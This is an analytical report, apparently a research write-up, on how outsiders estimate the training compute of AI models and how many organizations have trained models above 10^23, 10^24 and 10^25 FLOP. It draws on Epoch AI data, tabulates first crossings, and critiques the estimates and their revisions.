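
For several years, developers used nearly all of a model's training compute for pretraining. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the typical ratio of pretraining to post-training compute at about 100 to 1. An outsider could therefore estimate almost all of the total from the parameter count and the number of pretraining tokens.

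Reasoning models, of which OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) was an early example, changed this. After pretraining, developers train these models to work through a problem at length before answering. They mainly use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and the training software strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. In its example, cutting pretraining from $200 million to $20 million, with $2 million of later training in both cases, leaves performance about the same. Epoch AI describes the tenfold figure as rough, based on limited data and dependent on the test.

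If it is even approximately right, training compute can't be reliably estimated from benchmark scores for reasoning models. A curve fitted to older models would assign the $22 million model nearly ten times the compute it used. Reasoning models also use much more compute to answer each question, which raises their scores without any extra training. Epoch AI therefore doesn't impute training compute for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and lists them above 10^25 without a figure. Among the newest models, high training compute doesn't reliably mean high scores either. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news outlet Transformer, notes that evaluators didn't find xAI's Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models despite its record pretraining compute.

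Compute used for reinforcement learning is also hard to estimate from outside. Developers rarely disclose how many attempts the model made or how long each was, so an operation count that covers only the pretraining tokens misses this phase. The omission hardly mattered when reinforcement learning was 1% of the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that this compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pretraining compute to matching it in eight months.

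The hardware method has also become less reliable, because chip utilization is much lower during reinforcement learning than during pretraining. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI study of two Chinese developers, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15% to 35% utilization for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. Across those two reinforcement learning ranges, FLOP could differ twentyfold for the same chip time. If the split between pretraining and reinforcement learning is unknown, a modern run's total chip time is therefore a much weaker guide to its FLOP than it would have been in 2023.

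Imputation overestimates the training compute of models built by distillation. A model trained on the output of a stronger one gains some of the stronger model's ability without the compute that produced it. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. They also mention that GLM-5, from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), often identifies itself as Claude, but they give this little weight because the model could have learned to do so from AI-written text on the web.

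It's unclear how to count training compute for a distilled model. If a developer uses its own larger model to generate training data for a smaller one, the smaller model's total could reasonably include the larger model's training compute, only the compute used to generate the data, or neither. Epoch AI raises the question without settling it, though its totals do include the training compute of a base model that a developer builds on directly.

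For some recent models, outsiders can at best estimate compute from what they know about a related model. Epoch AI thinks that Anthropic used 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and that Sonnet 4 may be a scaled-up version of it. It thinks Opus 4 is larger still, probably at 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The list gives 1.5 × 10^26 for Opus 4 and marks the figure as speculative. Any error in the Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimate carries over to the Opus 4 estimate.

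### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Developers became less open as the estimation methods became less reliable. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores large AI companies out of 100 on what they reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the subjects on which companies revealed least. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which added new indicators in 2025 and rated Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But some established companies clearly did publish less. Stanford University (2025) reported that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 drew scrutiny from British lawmakers.

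Stanford HAI says outsiders can still estimate compute independently. That is true when a developer's chips and training schedule are known, but much less so when the main evidence is its models' test scores.

The information companies still disclose is more about money, chips and electricity than about models. Epoch AI's figures for Grok-2 and Grok-3 are high-precision partly because xAI and Elon Musk talked publicly about the company's cluster, although a company that advertises its hardware has some incentive to make it sound impressive. MiniMax and Z.ai published their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025.

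Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of each company's released models. Final training runs accounted for about 23% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, against an earlier estimate of 10% for OpenAI in 2024. The researchers ran 50,000 simulations with different values for utilization, chip prices and unknown FLOP totals to get ranges instead of single figures. This improves on assuming a fixed 40% utilization, but their study takes most of its FLOP figures from the database and does not offer a new way to find them.

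Spending still sets an upper limit on training compute. If MiniMax had spent its whole $141 million on one run, at $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilization, it would have bought about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. A run above 10^26 by MiniMax in that period is therefore very unlikely. The limit for Z.ai is less firm because its spending figure covers only computing services bought from other companies.

Epoch AI's newer work on compute is mostly about whole companies. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) presents estimates of the compute that five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. The estimate for OpenAI starts from the electrical power of its computing capacity, which the company disclosed as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. In early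 December 2026, Epoch AI's running list of its publications, *Our latest work*, had ten entries. Several were about chip shipments, data centers or company spending, and none introduced a new way to estimate a single model's compute.

For the largest developers, company totals are a poor guide to the compute used in any one run. Patel and Nishball put a cluster of 100,000 H100s at about 150 megawatts, so 1.9 gigawatts would supply roughly 1.3 million of them. At 40% utilization for 90 days, they would do about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, more than 180 times the estimate for GPT-4. But OpenAI uses much of its capacity to serve customers and run experiments, and the power figure doesn't show how much went into a particular model. The same problem arises with individual sites. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater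 site in Atlanta could do about 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in the 90 to 100 days that OpenAI needed for one. In 2023, knowing the cluster and the dates was nearly enough to estimate a run, but with sites this large an outsider also needs to know what share of the chips the developer used.

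## How many organizations have trained models above 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP?

Nobody publishes a count of organizations at either threshold, but Epoch AI's dated model lists are good enough to make one. Developers disclose more about models of this size than about the largest ones. Of the 81 models that Rahman and colleagues listed in April 2024, the public could download 38, and 86% of those 38 were between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. On Epoch AI's lists, at least 46 organizations had passed 10^23 by the end of 2024. The lists show 36 organizations at 10^24, or 33 after the corrections described below.

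| Year | Models above 10^23 released that year | Organizations above 10^23, cumulative (own tally) | Models above 10^24 released that year (own tally) | Organizations above 10^24, active (own tally) | Organizations above 10^24, cumulative (own tally) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2019 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2020 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 8 (own tally) | 9 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
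| 2022 | 21 | 14 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 2023 | 42 | at least 32 | 19 | 15 | 20 |
| 2024 | at least 63 (own tally) | at least 46 | 52 | 26 | 36 |
| 2025 | | | 10 (to mid-March) | 15 (to mid-March) | 42 (to mid-March) |
| 2026 | | | | | |

The columns come from different copies of the data. The published model counts at 10^23 come from Rahman and colleagues, whose data ended on March 31, 2024. The 2021 model count and the organization counts to 2022 come from the August 2026 copy of Epoch AI's table of models and clusters. Everything at 10^24 comes from *Compute-intensive models*, an Epoch AI table whose newest entry is from March 16, 2025. Organizations with the same corporate parent count as one, and a model counts for every developer listed for it. The cells for 2026 are empty because none of these copies supports a count for that year.

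The counts of organizations above 10^23 FLOP for 2023 and 2024 are minimums, because a developer whose models all fall between 10^23 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP could easily be missing. The true totals are probably a good deal higher. Fourteen organizations had passed 10^23 FLOP before 2023. The models of about 6 × 10^23 FLOP or more in *Compute-intensive models* add 16 organizations in 2023, including Anthropic, Alibaba, Tencent, xAI and Shanghai AI Lab. BloombergGPT, which is smaller, adds Bloomberg and Johns Hopkins University. Another 14 organizations follow in 2024, including Mistral, DeepSeek, Apple and Databricks.

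### First crossings at 10^23

DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero crossed 10^23 FLOP in 2017, and no other model on the April 2024 list did so for more than two years. The obvious candidate to fill the gap is AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II. Rahman and colleagues reported no game-playing models in their data after the two AlphaGo systems, so they either put AlphaStar below the threshold or had no estimate for it.

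Later copies of the data suggest that this may have changed. In June 2025, the data for Our World in Data's *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* (2025) began in 2017. By September, the data for its *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2017* (2025) began in 2019, and by May 2026 Our World in Data had changed the title to "since 2019". The simplest explanation is that Epoch AI had dropped the 2017 models, perhaps after revising their estimates, and that the earliest model left on its list was from 2019. The chart descriptions don't name that model. If it is AlphaStar, DeepMind would still be the first organization above 10^23, but in 2019 instead of 2017, and the count for 2018 would be zero.

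In 2020 Google's Meena and OpenAI's GPT-3 brought the number of organizations to two, counting Google and DeepMind as one because they have the same parent. Both models generate text, and language models have dominated the list ever since. Of the 81 models on the list in April 2024, 69 were language models and five more combined language with images.

The number of organizations that had trained a model above 10^23 FLOP rose from two to nine in 2021 and to 14 in 2022. Meta, one of the 2022 newcomers, released OPT-175B in May 2022, the first model above 10^23 FLOP that anyone could download. By April 2024, Meta had released a dozen downloadable models at this scale. Universities could then reach a listed training compute above 10^23 FLOP by fine-tuning one of these models.

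Rahman and colleagues found that Google, Meta, DeepMind, Hugging Face and OpenAI had the most confirmed models above 10^23 FLOP. Anthropic and Alibaba ranked higher when unconfirmed models were included. Of the 81 models, companies developed 71 alone and six with universities. Universities alone developed two, and government institutions developed the other two.

### First crossings at 10^24

*Compute-intensive models* has 90 models above 10^24. The earliest four, all from late 2021, bring in six organizations.

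| Date | Model | Organizations | Listed compute (FLOP) | Confidence label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | FLAN 137B | Google | 2.0 × 10^24 | Confident |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft, Nvidia | 1.2 × 10^24 | none |
| December 2021 | EXAONE 1.0 | LG | 1.7 × 10^24 | Speculative |
| December 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, Peng Cheng Laboratory | 1.0 × 10^24 | Confident |

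Most of these crossings look doubtful. FLAN is a version of LaMDA, an earlier Google language model, that Google trained further to follow instructions. This extra training took less than 2% of the total time, so the two models should have used almost the same compute. But LaMDA doesn't appear among the table's models above 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The FLAN estimate uses the formula from the previous section with 137 billion parameters and 2.49 trillion tokens, which is the size of the dataset, and Google may have trained on only part of it.

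The calculation in Epoch AI's notes gives 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP for Megatron-Turing NLG, as does the August 2026 copy. With that figure, neither Microsoft nor Nvidia crossed 10^24 in 2021. Nvidia's first crossing with a model of its own moves to June 2024 (Nemotron-4 340B). Microsoft had not crossed it by March 2025, because its largest other model in the table, Phi-4, is at 9.3 × 10^23.

LG's entry is a guess at how much computation the image data needed. According to the December 2021 description that Epoch AI quotes, LG was still training the 300-billion-parameter version that the estimate is based on. LG is also not among the 2021 newcomers in the August 2026 copy. Its first model to cross with a reported figure is EXAONE 3.5 32B, from December 2024, at 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP.

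That leaves ERNIE 3.0 Titan, whose estimate is only 4% above 10^24 FLOP. The first model clearly above 10^24 is Google's PaLM, from April 2022, at 2.5 × 10^24. Google reported PaLM's chip count, training time and utilization, so this estimate is much better than the four earlier ones. The date also fits the trend line of Sevilla and colleagues, which had almost reached 10^24 by then.

OpenAI was the only organization to pass 10^24 FLOP for the first time in 2022, with GPT-3.5 in November. The model's compute estimate of 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP is labeled Speculative. The other four models above 10^24 FLOP that year were PaLM and three of its variants.

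Thirteen more organizations followed in 2023:

- April to August: SenseTime, Inflection AI, Anthropic and Mianbi Intelligence (a Chinese start-up).
- September: the Technology Innovation Institute, Tigerobo, Tencent and Amazon.
- October to December: the Korean telecom company KT, the phone maker vivo, xAI, Alibaba and XVERSE.

The evidence for these compute figures ranges from very good to almost none. The Technology Innovation Institute published the compute for Falcon-180B. For Mianbi's Luca 2.0, Epoch AI knew only that the model had about 100 billion parameters, so it assumed 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, and arrived at 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. SenseTime's entry combines two rough methods. One assumes the company used its entire cluster of 27,000 chips for 30 days at 30% utilization, and the other applies the 20-token rule to 180 billion parameters. Both give 3.9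 × 10^24 FLOP, but neither uses a reported training time or token count, so their agreement means little.

Inflection-1 is listed at 1.0001 × 10^24 FLOP, which looks like a placeholder. Inflection had said only that the model was in a class with no more compute than PaLM. Its next model, Inflection-2, has a stated total of about 10^25 FLOP, so Inflection belongs in the 2023 count whatever the true figure for Inflection-1 is.

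Another 16 organizations crossed 10^24 FLOP in 2024. Meta was surprisingly late. Llama 2-70B fell short of the threshold, and Meta crossed it only in January 2024 with Code Llama-70B, which added 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP of training on code. By then at least 17 other organizations had listed models above 10^24 FLOP, even after corrections.

The pace of new crossings fell sharply during 2024. Thirteen of the 16 newcomers crossed by the end of June, and only Apple, China Telecom and AI Singapore crossed later. The number of models hardly changed, with 25 in the first half of the year and 27 in the second, so organizations that had already crossed accounted for nearly all the later releases. Part of the slowdown may be an artifact of the data, because Epoch AI can take months to add models from lesser-known developers and the table ends in March 2025. But apart from Apple and China Telecom, it is hard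 to name a large technology company that had not crossed by mid-2024.

Two of the 36 organizations in the 2024 total pass 10^24 FLOP only if Meta's compute is counted. Tigerobo added between 1 and 2 × 10^23 FLOP to Llama 2-70B, and AI Singapore added about 8 × 10^22 to Llama 3.1-70B. Tigerobo's own training still passes 10^23, but AI Singapore's passes neither threshold. Without these two and Microsoft, the cumulative count at 10^24 is 4 for 2021, 5 for 2022, 17 for 2023 and 33 for 2024. Epoch AI's figures for Google's FLAN and LG's EXAONE 1.0 are doubtful, but the corrected counts still include both models because there is no clear replacement for those figures.

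The total is also sensitive to small errors in the estimates. For 11 of the 36 organizations, the largest model is below 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP. If all the estimates were 25% too high, the total would fall to 25.

All six organizations added in early 2025 are developers of one model, Evo 2, which is trained on DNA sequences. Its eight listed developers are the Arc Institute, Stanford University, Nvidia, Liquid, Goodfire, Columbia University and two campuses of the University of California. Nvidia and Berkeley had already crossed the threshold. The other six raise the cumulative count from 36 to 42, although there is no sign that each of them could have trained such a model alone. Crediting only the Arc Institute would make the count 37. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, adds at least one more organization after the table ends.

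A few developers also account for a large share of the models. Google has 11 of the 90 models above 10^24 FLOP, Meta has nine, and Alibaba and Nvidia have eight each. The four companies had a part in 35 altogether. Nvidia's count is slightly inflated because three of its eight models are versions of a single project built on Alibaba's Qwen2-72B.

The number of organizations above 10^24 FLOP grew faster than the number above 10^23. Counting from Meena in January 2020, 14 organizations passed 10^23 in about three years, while 17 passed 10^24 within about two years of ERNIE 3.0 Titan. Counting from the AlphaGo systems would make growth at 10^23 look even slower, but they were such outliers at the time that Meena is the fairer starting point.

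### Published tallies of models

The published tallies at 10^23 are all cumulative counts of models. Epoch AI has released them at irregular intervals.

| Date of data | Models with an estimate above 10^23 | Unconfirmed models |
|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2024 | 81 | 86 |
| October 22, 2024 | 127 | 94 |
| March 16, 2025 | 225 (rows in the table) | |
| May 2025 | at least 324, probably including unconfirmed models | |

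Rahman and colleagues selected the unconfirmed models from those dated 2022 or later whose training compute was unknown. They excluded models with fewer than 3 billion parameters or 10 billion training data points, and models fine-tuned from others. They then checked the rest by hand and removed any that looked too small.

Confirmed and unconfirmed models are easy to mix up. In October 2024 Epoch AI advertised a database of "over 200 models" above the threshold and broke down the types of "221 large-scale models with known compute". But the 221 included 127 confirmed models and 94 unconfirmed ones, whose compute is by definition not known.

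The May 2025 figure of at least 324 probably also includes both confirmed and unconfirmed models. Epoch AI described those models as probably above 10^23 FLOP, and the 225 models from March plus the 94 unconfirmed ones from October would make 319. The count therefore probably rose from 221 to 324 in seven months, an increase of less than 50%. Comparing 324 with only the 127 confirmed models from October would probably overstate the growth, making the count appear to have multiplied by about two and a half.

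No later total seems to be available. In October 2026 Epoch AI said its whole database covered over 3,600 models and defined the large-scale category, but didn't state how many models were in that category.

### Why the past changes

Epoch AI has given three different counts of models above 10^23 FLOP for 2020: 2, 5 and 11. The 2 and the 11 are from the same study. Most of the disagreement comes from mixing annual and cumulative counts, and one number probably has the wrong year.

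Rahman and colleagues reported that two models were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP in 2020 alone, which would be Meena and GPT-3.

The 5 is cumulative. In October 2024 Epoch AI wrote that the number of models had grown from two in 2017 to five by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024. The April study would give four by the end of 2020 (two AlphaGo systems, Meena and GPT-3), one fewer than the revised data.

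The figure of 11 appears in the April study's summary, which reads "Only 11 models exceeded 10^23 FLOP in 2020" and compares this with 81 models by 2024. The 81 is a cumulative total, so the 11 presumably is too, but only four models had crossed the threshold by the end of 2020. The study counts 2 models for 2017, 2 for 2020, 21 for 2022 and 42 for 2023, which leaves 14 of the 81 for 2021 and the first three months of 2024 combined. The 11 would match the cumulative total at the end of 2021 if seven of those 14 were from that year.

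The summary probably gave the total for 2021 under the label of 2020. Adding the 21 models from 2022 to 11 gives 32, the number Epoch AI reported in October for 2022. The August 2026 copy has eight models from 2021, close to the seven that this explanation requires.

The cumulative count for 2022 seems to have been 32 in both April and October, so the fifth model by 2020 may have appeared because Epoch AI moved one model's date from 2021 to 2020. It could also have added one model and removed another. Neither change would affect the overall trend, but so few models existed by 2020 that one more raised the count by a quarter.

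Counts for more recent years change mainly because older models are added later. The number of confirmed models rose by 98 between October 2024 and March 2025, and new releases alone don't seem to explain that. Only 21 of the 108 largest models in the March table came out after October 22. If the share were the same among the smaller models, about 44 of the 225 models would be new, and the other 54 or so added since October would have already existed then. The main table's count of 42 models for 2023 was made only three months after that year ended, so it is probably too low.

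## How many organizations have trained models above 10^25 FLOP?

By mid-2025, 12 organizations had announced a model with an estimated training compute above 10^25 FLOP. This count comes from Epoch AI's list of 33 such models, with organizations that share a corporate parent counted as one. OpenAI was the only organization above the threshold for eight months after it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Ten more crossed it between November 2023 and October 2024, and Huawei was the only newcomer in the first half of 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have probably crossed it since then, which would make 15, but none of the three has published a compute total that would confirm this.

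Unlike at the lower thresholds, joint models and missing compute figures don't affect the count here. Every model on the list has a single developer, and the eight models without a compute figure are all from OpenAI or Google, which have other models above 10^25 FLOP.

### Where the 33 models come from

Epoch AI started with the releases of seven companies that had enough chips, then searched leaderboards for models from other developers. Its usual cutoff was the lowest score among the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. For Chinese developers, it used a lower cutoff and examined every model that outscored those trained with just under 10^25 FLOP, such as Yi-Lightning and Llama 3-70B, on two China-focused leaderboards, CompassRank and CompassArena. It also checked the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face.

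These searches work well for models that people can download or test. They would have missed Metabrain, which the oil company Saudi Aramco announced in March 2024 and never released. Its database entry cites an article in an offshore-industry news outlet.

The only models on the list outside language are three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3. They add no organizations to the count because both companies are already on the list for their language models. Epoch AI compared image generators with Stable Diffusion 3, which used less than 10^23 FLOP, and concluded that none was above 10^25. It also looked for audio, biology and game-playing models at this scale and found none.

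### The twelve first crossings

The release dates and most of the reasoning in this table come from *Compute-intensive models*. The last column is a tally of the mid-2025 list.

| Organization | First model above 10^25 | Date | Estimate (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate | Models on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 15, 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Second-hand reports of chips and training time | 8 |
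| Inflection AI | Inflection-2 | November 22, 2023 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Company's own total | 2 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 6, 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Test scores and a guess at the hardware | 6 |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-4 (0116) | January 17, 2024 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Disclosed tokens, guessed parameters | 2 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large | February 26, 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Training cost | 2 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | March 4, 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | Test scores | 5 |
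| Saudi Aramco | Metabrain | March 4, 2024 | 1.05 × 10^25 | Parameters and "data points" from a news article | 1 |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B | June 14, 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 | Disclosed parameters and tokens | 1 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1-405B | July 23, 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Company's own total | 2 |
| xAI | Grok-2 | August 13, 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 | Company's comparisons with other models | 2 |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro | October 28, 2024 | 2.5 × 10^25 | Unconfirmed parameters and data size | 1 |
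| Huawei | Pangu Ultra | 2025 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Parameters and dataset size | 1 |

Three organizations crossed 10^25 FLOP in 2023, eight in 2024 and one in 2025. The pace was faster at 10^24 FLOP, where 17 organizations crossed within about two years of the first.

The evidence is best for Meta and Nvidia. The mid-2025 list describes Llama 3.1-405B's total as calculated from parameters and data, but according to the notes in *Compute-intensive models*, Meta also reported it in its paper. The product of 6, 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens gives the same total, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. For Nemotron-4, Nvidia published the parameters (340 billion), the tokens (9 trillion), the number of H100s (up to 6,144) and the utilization (41% to 42%), but not the training time. At that utilization, 6,144 H100s would need about 84 days to perform 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is a normal length for a large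 run.

Inflection AI is the only other company among the twelve that stated a total, which it gave as "~10²⁵ FLOPs", so the true figure could be slightly under the threshold. The database lists 1.001 × 10²⁵, but the last digit comes only from a quirk in the database software.

xAI's figure for Grok-2 depends on its figure for Grok-3. xAI said that Grok-2 used more compute than GPT-4 and that Grok-3 used around 15 times as much as Grok-2. Dividing the Grok-3 estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 by 15 gives about 3 × 10^25. An earlier model, Grok-1.5 from March 2024, is listed at 9.3 × 10^24, which is just the geometric mean of the estimates for Grok-1 and Grok-2. xAI may have crossed a few months earlier than the table shows, but still in 2024.

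The compute estimates for individual OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models are rough, but it is fairly certain that all three organizations have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP. The 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, so most of it is above the threshold. The estimate for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra is labeled Speculative, but it is five times the threshold. Google had already come close in May 2023 with PaLM 2, estimated at 7.3 × 10^24 from parameter and token counts leaked to CNBC. The estimate for Claude 3 Opus, apparently Anthropic's first model above the threshold, was inferred from test scores alone. Even if that model was below 10^25, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would put Anthropic above it by February 2025, because the low end of its estimated range is 1.1 × 10^25.

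The estimates for Zhipu and ByteDance are less certain than their high-precision grade in the mid-2025 list suggests. They apparently received that grade because they use the operation-counting formula, but some of the inputs are guesses. Zhipu disclosed that it trained GLM-4 on ten trillion tokens, but the figure of 200 billion parameters comes from an estimate that cites no source. Zhipu's paper implies only that GLM-4 was larger than its 130-billion-parameter predecessor, and with fewer than 167 billion parameters the model would fall below the threshold. Zhipu would probably stay in the 2024 count even then, because its GLM-4-Plus, from August 2024, is listed at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, an estimate based on test scores.

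ByteDance's inclusion depends on one model, Doubao-pro. Its parameter count, 500 billion, comes from a post on Xueqiu, a Chinese social network for investors, which said that ByteDance was training models of 500 billion and 800 billion parameters. The token count is based on a claim that ByteDance had 500 terabytes of data and used about 10% of it, which gives 50 terabytes, or about 8.35 trillion tokens. *Compute-intensive models* labels the result Speculative, which seems right. With that many tokens, the model would need at least 200 billion parameters to pass 10^25 FLOP.

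The estimate that Mistral first passed 10^25 FLOP with Mistral Large is based on the model's reported cost of less than €20 million. At €1.90 per H100-hour, €20 million buys about 10.5 million hours, which is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% utilization. But €20 million is an upper limit. At the same price and utilization, a cost below about €17.8 million would put the model under the threshold. At 40% utilization, a cost slightly below €17.8 million would still put it above.

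Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, is some evidence that Mistral has crossed the threshold. The estimate of its training compute, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, combines guesses about the training cluster and the likely scale-up from Mistral Large with the model's MMLU score. However, the model has only 123 billion parameters, so it would have needed about 29 trillion training tokens to reach that total, compared with the 15.6 trillion Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B, released the same month. The estimate may well be too high, though half as much compute would still exceed 10^25 FLOP.

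Aramco is the least convincing of the twelve cases. The company said its model had 250 billion parameters and was trained on seven trillion "data points" from more than 90 years of company history. The estimate of its training compute treats each data point as a token, which may be wrong, and is only 5% above the threshold. Aramco never released the model, so nobody outside the company can check the estimate against test scores.

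The estimate for Huawei is also only about 10% above the threshold, but the evidence is better. The estimate uses the parameter count and dataset size, and Huawei's developers compared their compute with that of other models.

### Active and cumulative counts

We tallied the counts below from the same list. The active count is based on announcements, so it includes Aramco in 2024 for Metabrain, which Aramco announced but didn't release.

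| Year | New organizations | Cumulative | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2022 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2024 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| 2025 (to mid-year) | 1 | 12 | 6 |

Every organization that had crossed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024 was active in 2024. Inflection AI's inclusion is doubtful because it depends on the list's generous compute figure for Inflection-2.5. Without Inflection AI, the active count for 2024 is 10.

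The six active organizations in the first half of 2025 were OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Huawei. Meta is included only for Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training, so counting only finished models would leave five organizations. Including Google is a judgment, because none of its 2025 models on the list has a compute figure.

As of mid-2025, Nvidia, ByteDance and Aramco each had one model on the list, all from 2024. Inflection AI, Mistral and Zhipu each had two, none later than 2024. Huawei also had only one, but it had just joined the list.

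Half a year is a short time in which to release another model of this size, so an organization's absence from the list doesn't mean it had stopped training at this scale. In January 2025, for example, Nvidia released Cosmos, a family of video models for robotics and self-driving cars. *Compute-intensive models* estimates that the whole family took 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming that Nvidia used 10,000 H100s for three months at 40% utilization. It assigns a fifth of that, 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, to the Cosmos model in the table. By this estimate, Nvidia was still using well over 10^25 FLOP in total but had spread it over several models. ByteDance may also have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP in 2025, since its video generator Seedance is among 22 models that Epoch AI thinks are below the threshold but can't confidently rule out.

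*Compute-intensive models*, whose newest entry is from March 2025, has 20 models above 10^25 FLOP from 11 organizations. The mid-2025 list has 13 more models, some of them older ones without compute figures. Only one is from a new organization, which suggests that training at this scale had become concentrated.

### Why some strong developers were missing

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all had highly rated models by mid-2025, but none was on the list of organizations that had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, mainly because they trained smaller or sparser models than Meta or OpenAI did.

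DeepSeek-V3, from the end of 2024, is the clearest case. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but each token passes through only about 37 billion of them. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

which matches the total that *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) attributes to DeepSeek's own report. That is a third of the threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25 and would wrongly put DeepSeek well above it.

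The EU's AI Act guidelines also use active parameters, according to *Thomson* (2026), a technical report by developers who applied the guidelines to their own models. Under this method, a very large model can stay below the legal threshold.

Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, only 5% more than DeepSeek used for V3. But each token passed through all 405 billion of Llama's parameters, so Meta used about 11 times as much compute. DeepSeek would have needed about 45 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP with V3's design.

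Meta's extra compute did not produce a better model than DeepSeek-V3. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 scored 80 on the quality index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, higher than any other downloadable model and within about ten points of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The study puts DeepSeek-V3's training compute at about a tenth of GPT-4's, but the usual estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 makes it closer to a sixth.

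Moonshot took the same approach with its model. The Kimi Team's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives 15.5 trillion training tokens and 32 billion active parameters out of one trillion, which works out to 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, a dense model, fell short of 10^25 FLOP because it was small. Alibaba trained its 72.7 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens, which took 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and 23 trillion tokens would have been enough to cross the threshold. China Telecom's TeleChat2-115B (6.9 × 10^24) and the start-up Reka's Reka Core (8.4 × 10^24) were also close. The Reka Core estimate assumes two months of training on about 5,000 chips, and a third month would put it above 10^25.

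Lack of money probably didn't keep these companies below the threshold. Renting enough H100s for 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million at recent prices. Buying hardware costs more, but *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* calculates that $31 million of it would be enough, even when split into clusters too small for any proposed registration rule. Many companies could afford that. The count of 12 therefore includes only those that chose to train a model above the threshold and disclosed enough for outsiders to notice, and is much smaller than the number that could have trained one.

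### Crossings since mid-2025

Epoch AI's list stops in mid-2025, so it omits two later models that Epoch AI estimates were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* cites a 2026 Epoch AI estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5. Both developers had already trained a model above the threshold, so neither model changes the cumulative count.

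Three developers that were below 10^25 FLOP in 2025 are the most likely additions to the count. The available evidence for each follows.

| Developer | Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining compute (own calculation) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | 49 billion, disclosed | 32 to 33 trillion | 9.4 to 9.7 × 10^24 | Estimated from disclosed inputs |
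| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max (2025) | Undisclosed, of more than 1 trillion | 36 trillion, disclosed | Roughly 7 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 | Partly guessed |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max (2026) | 95 billion, unconfirmed, of 2.4 trillion | Undisclosed | Above 10^25 with more than 17.5 trillion tokens | Guessed |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 (2026) | Undisclosed at launch, of 2.8 trillion | Undisclosed | Probably above 10^25 | Guessed |

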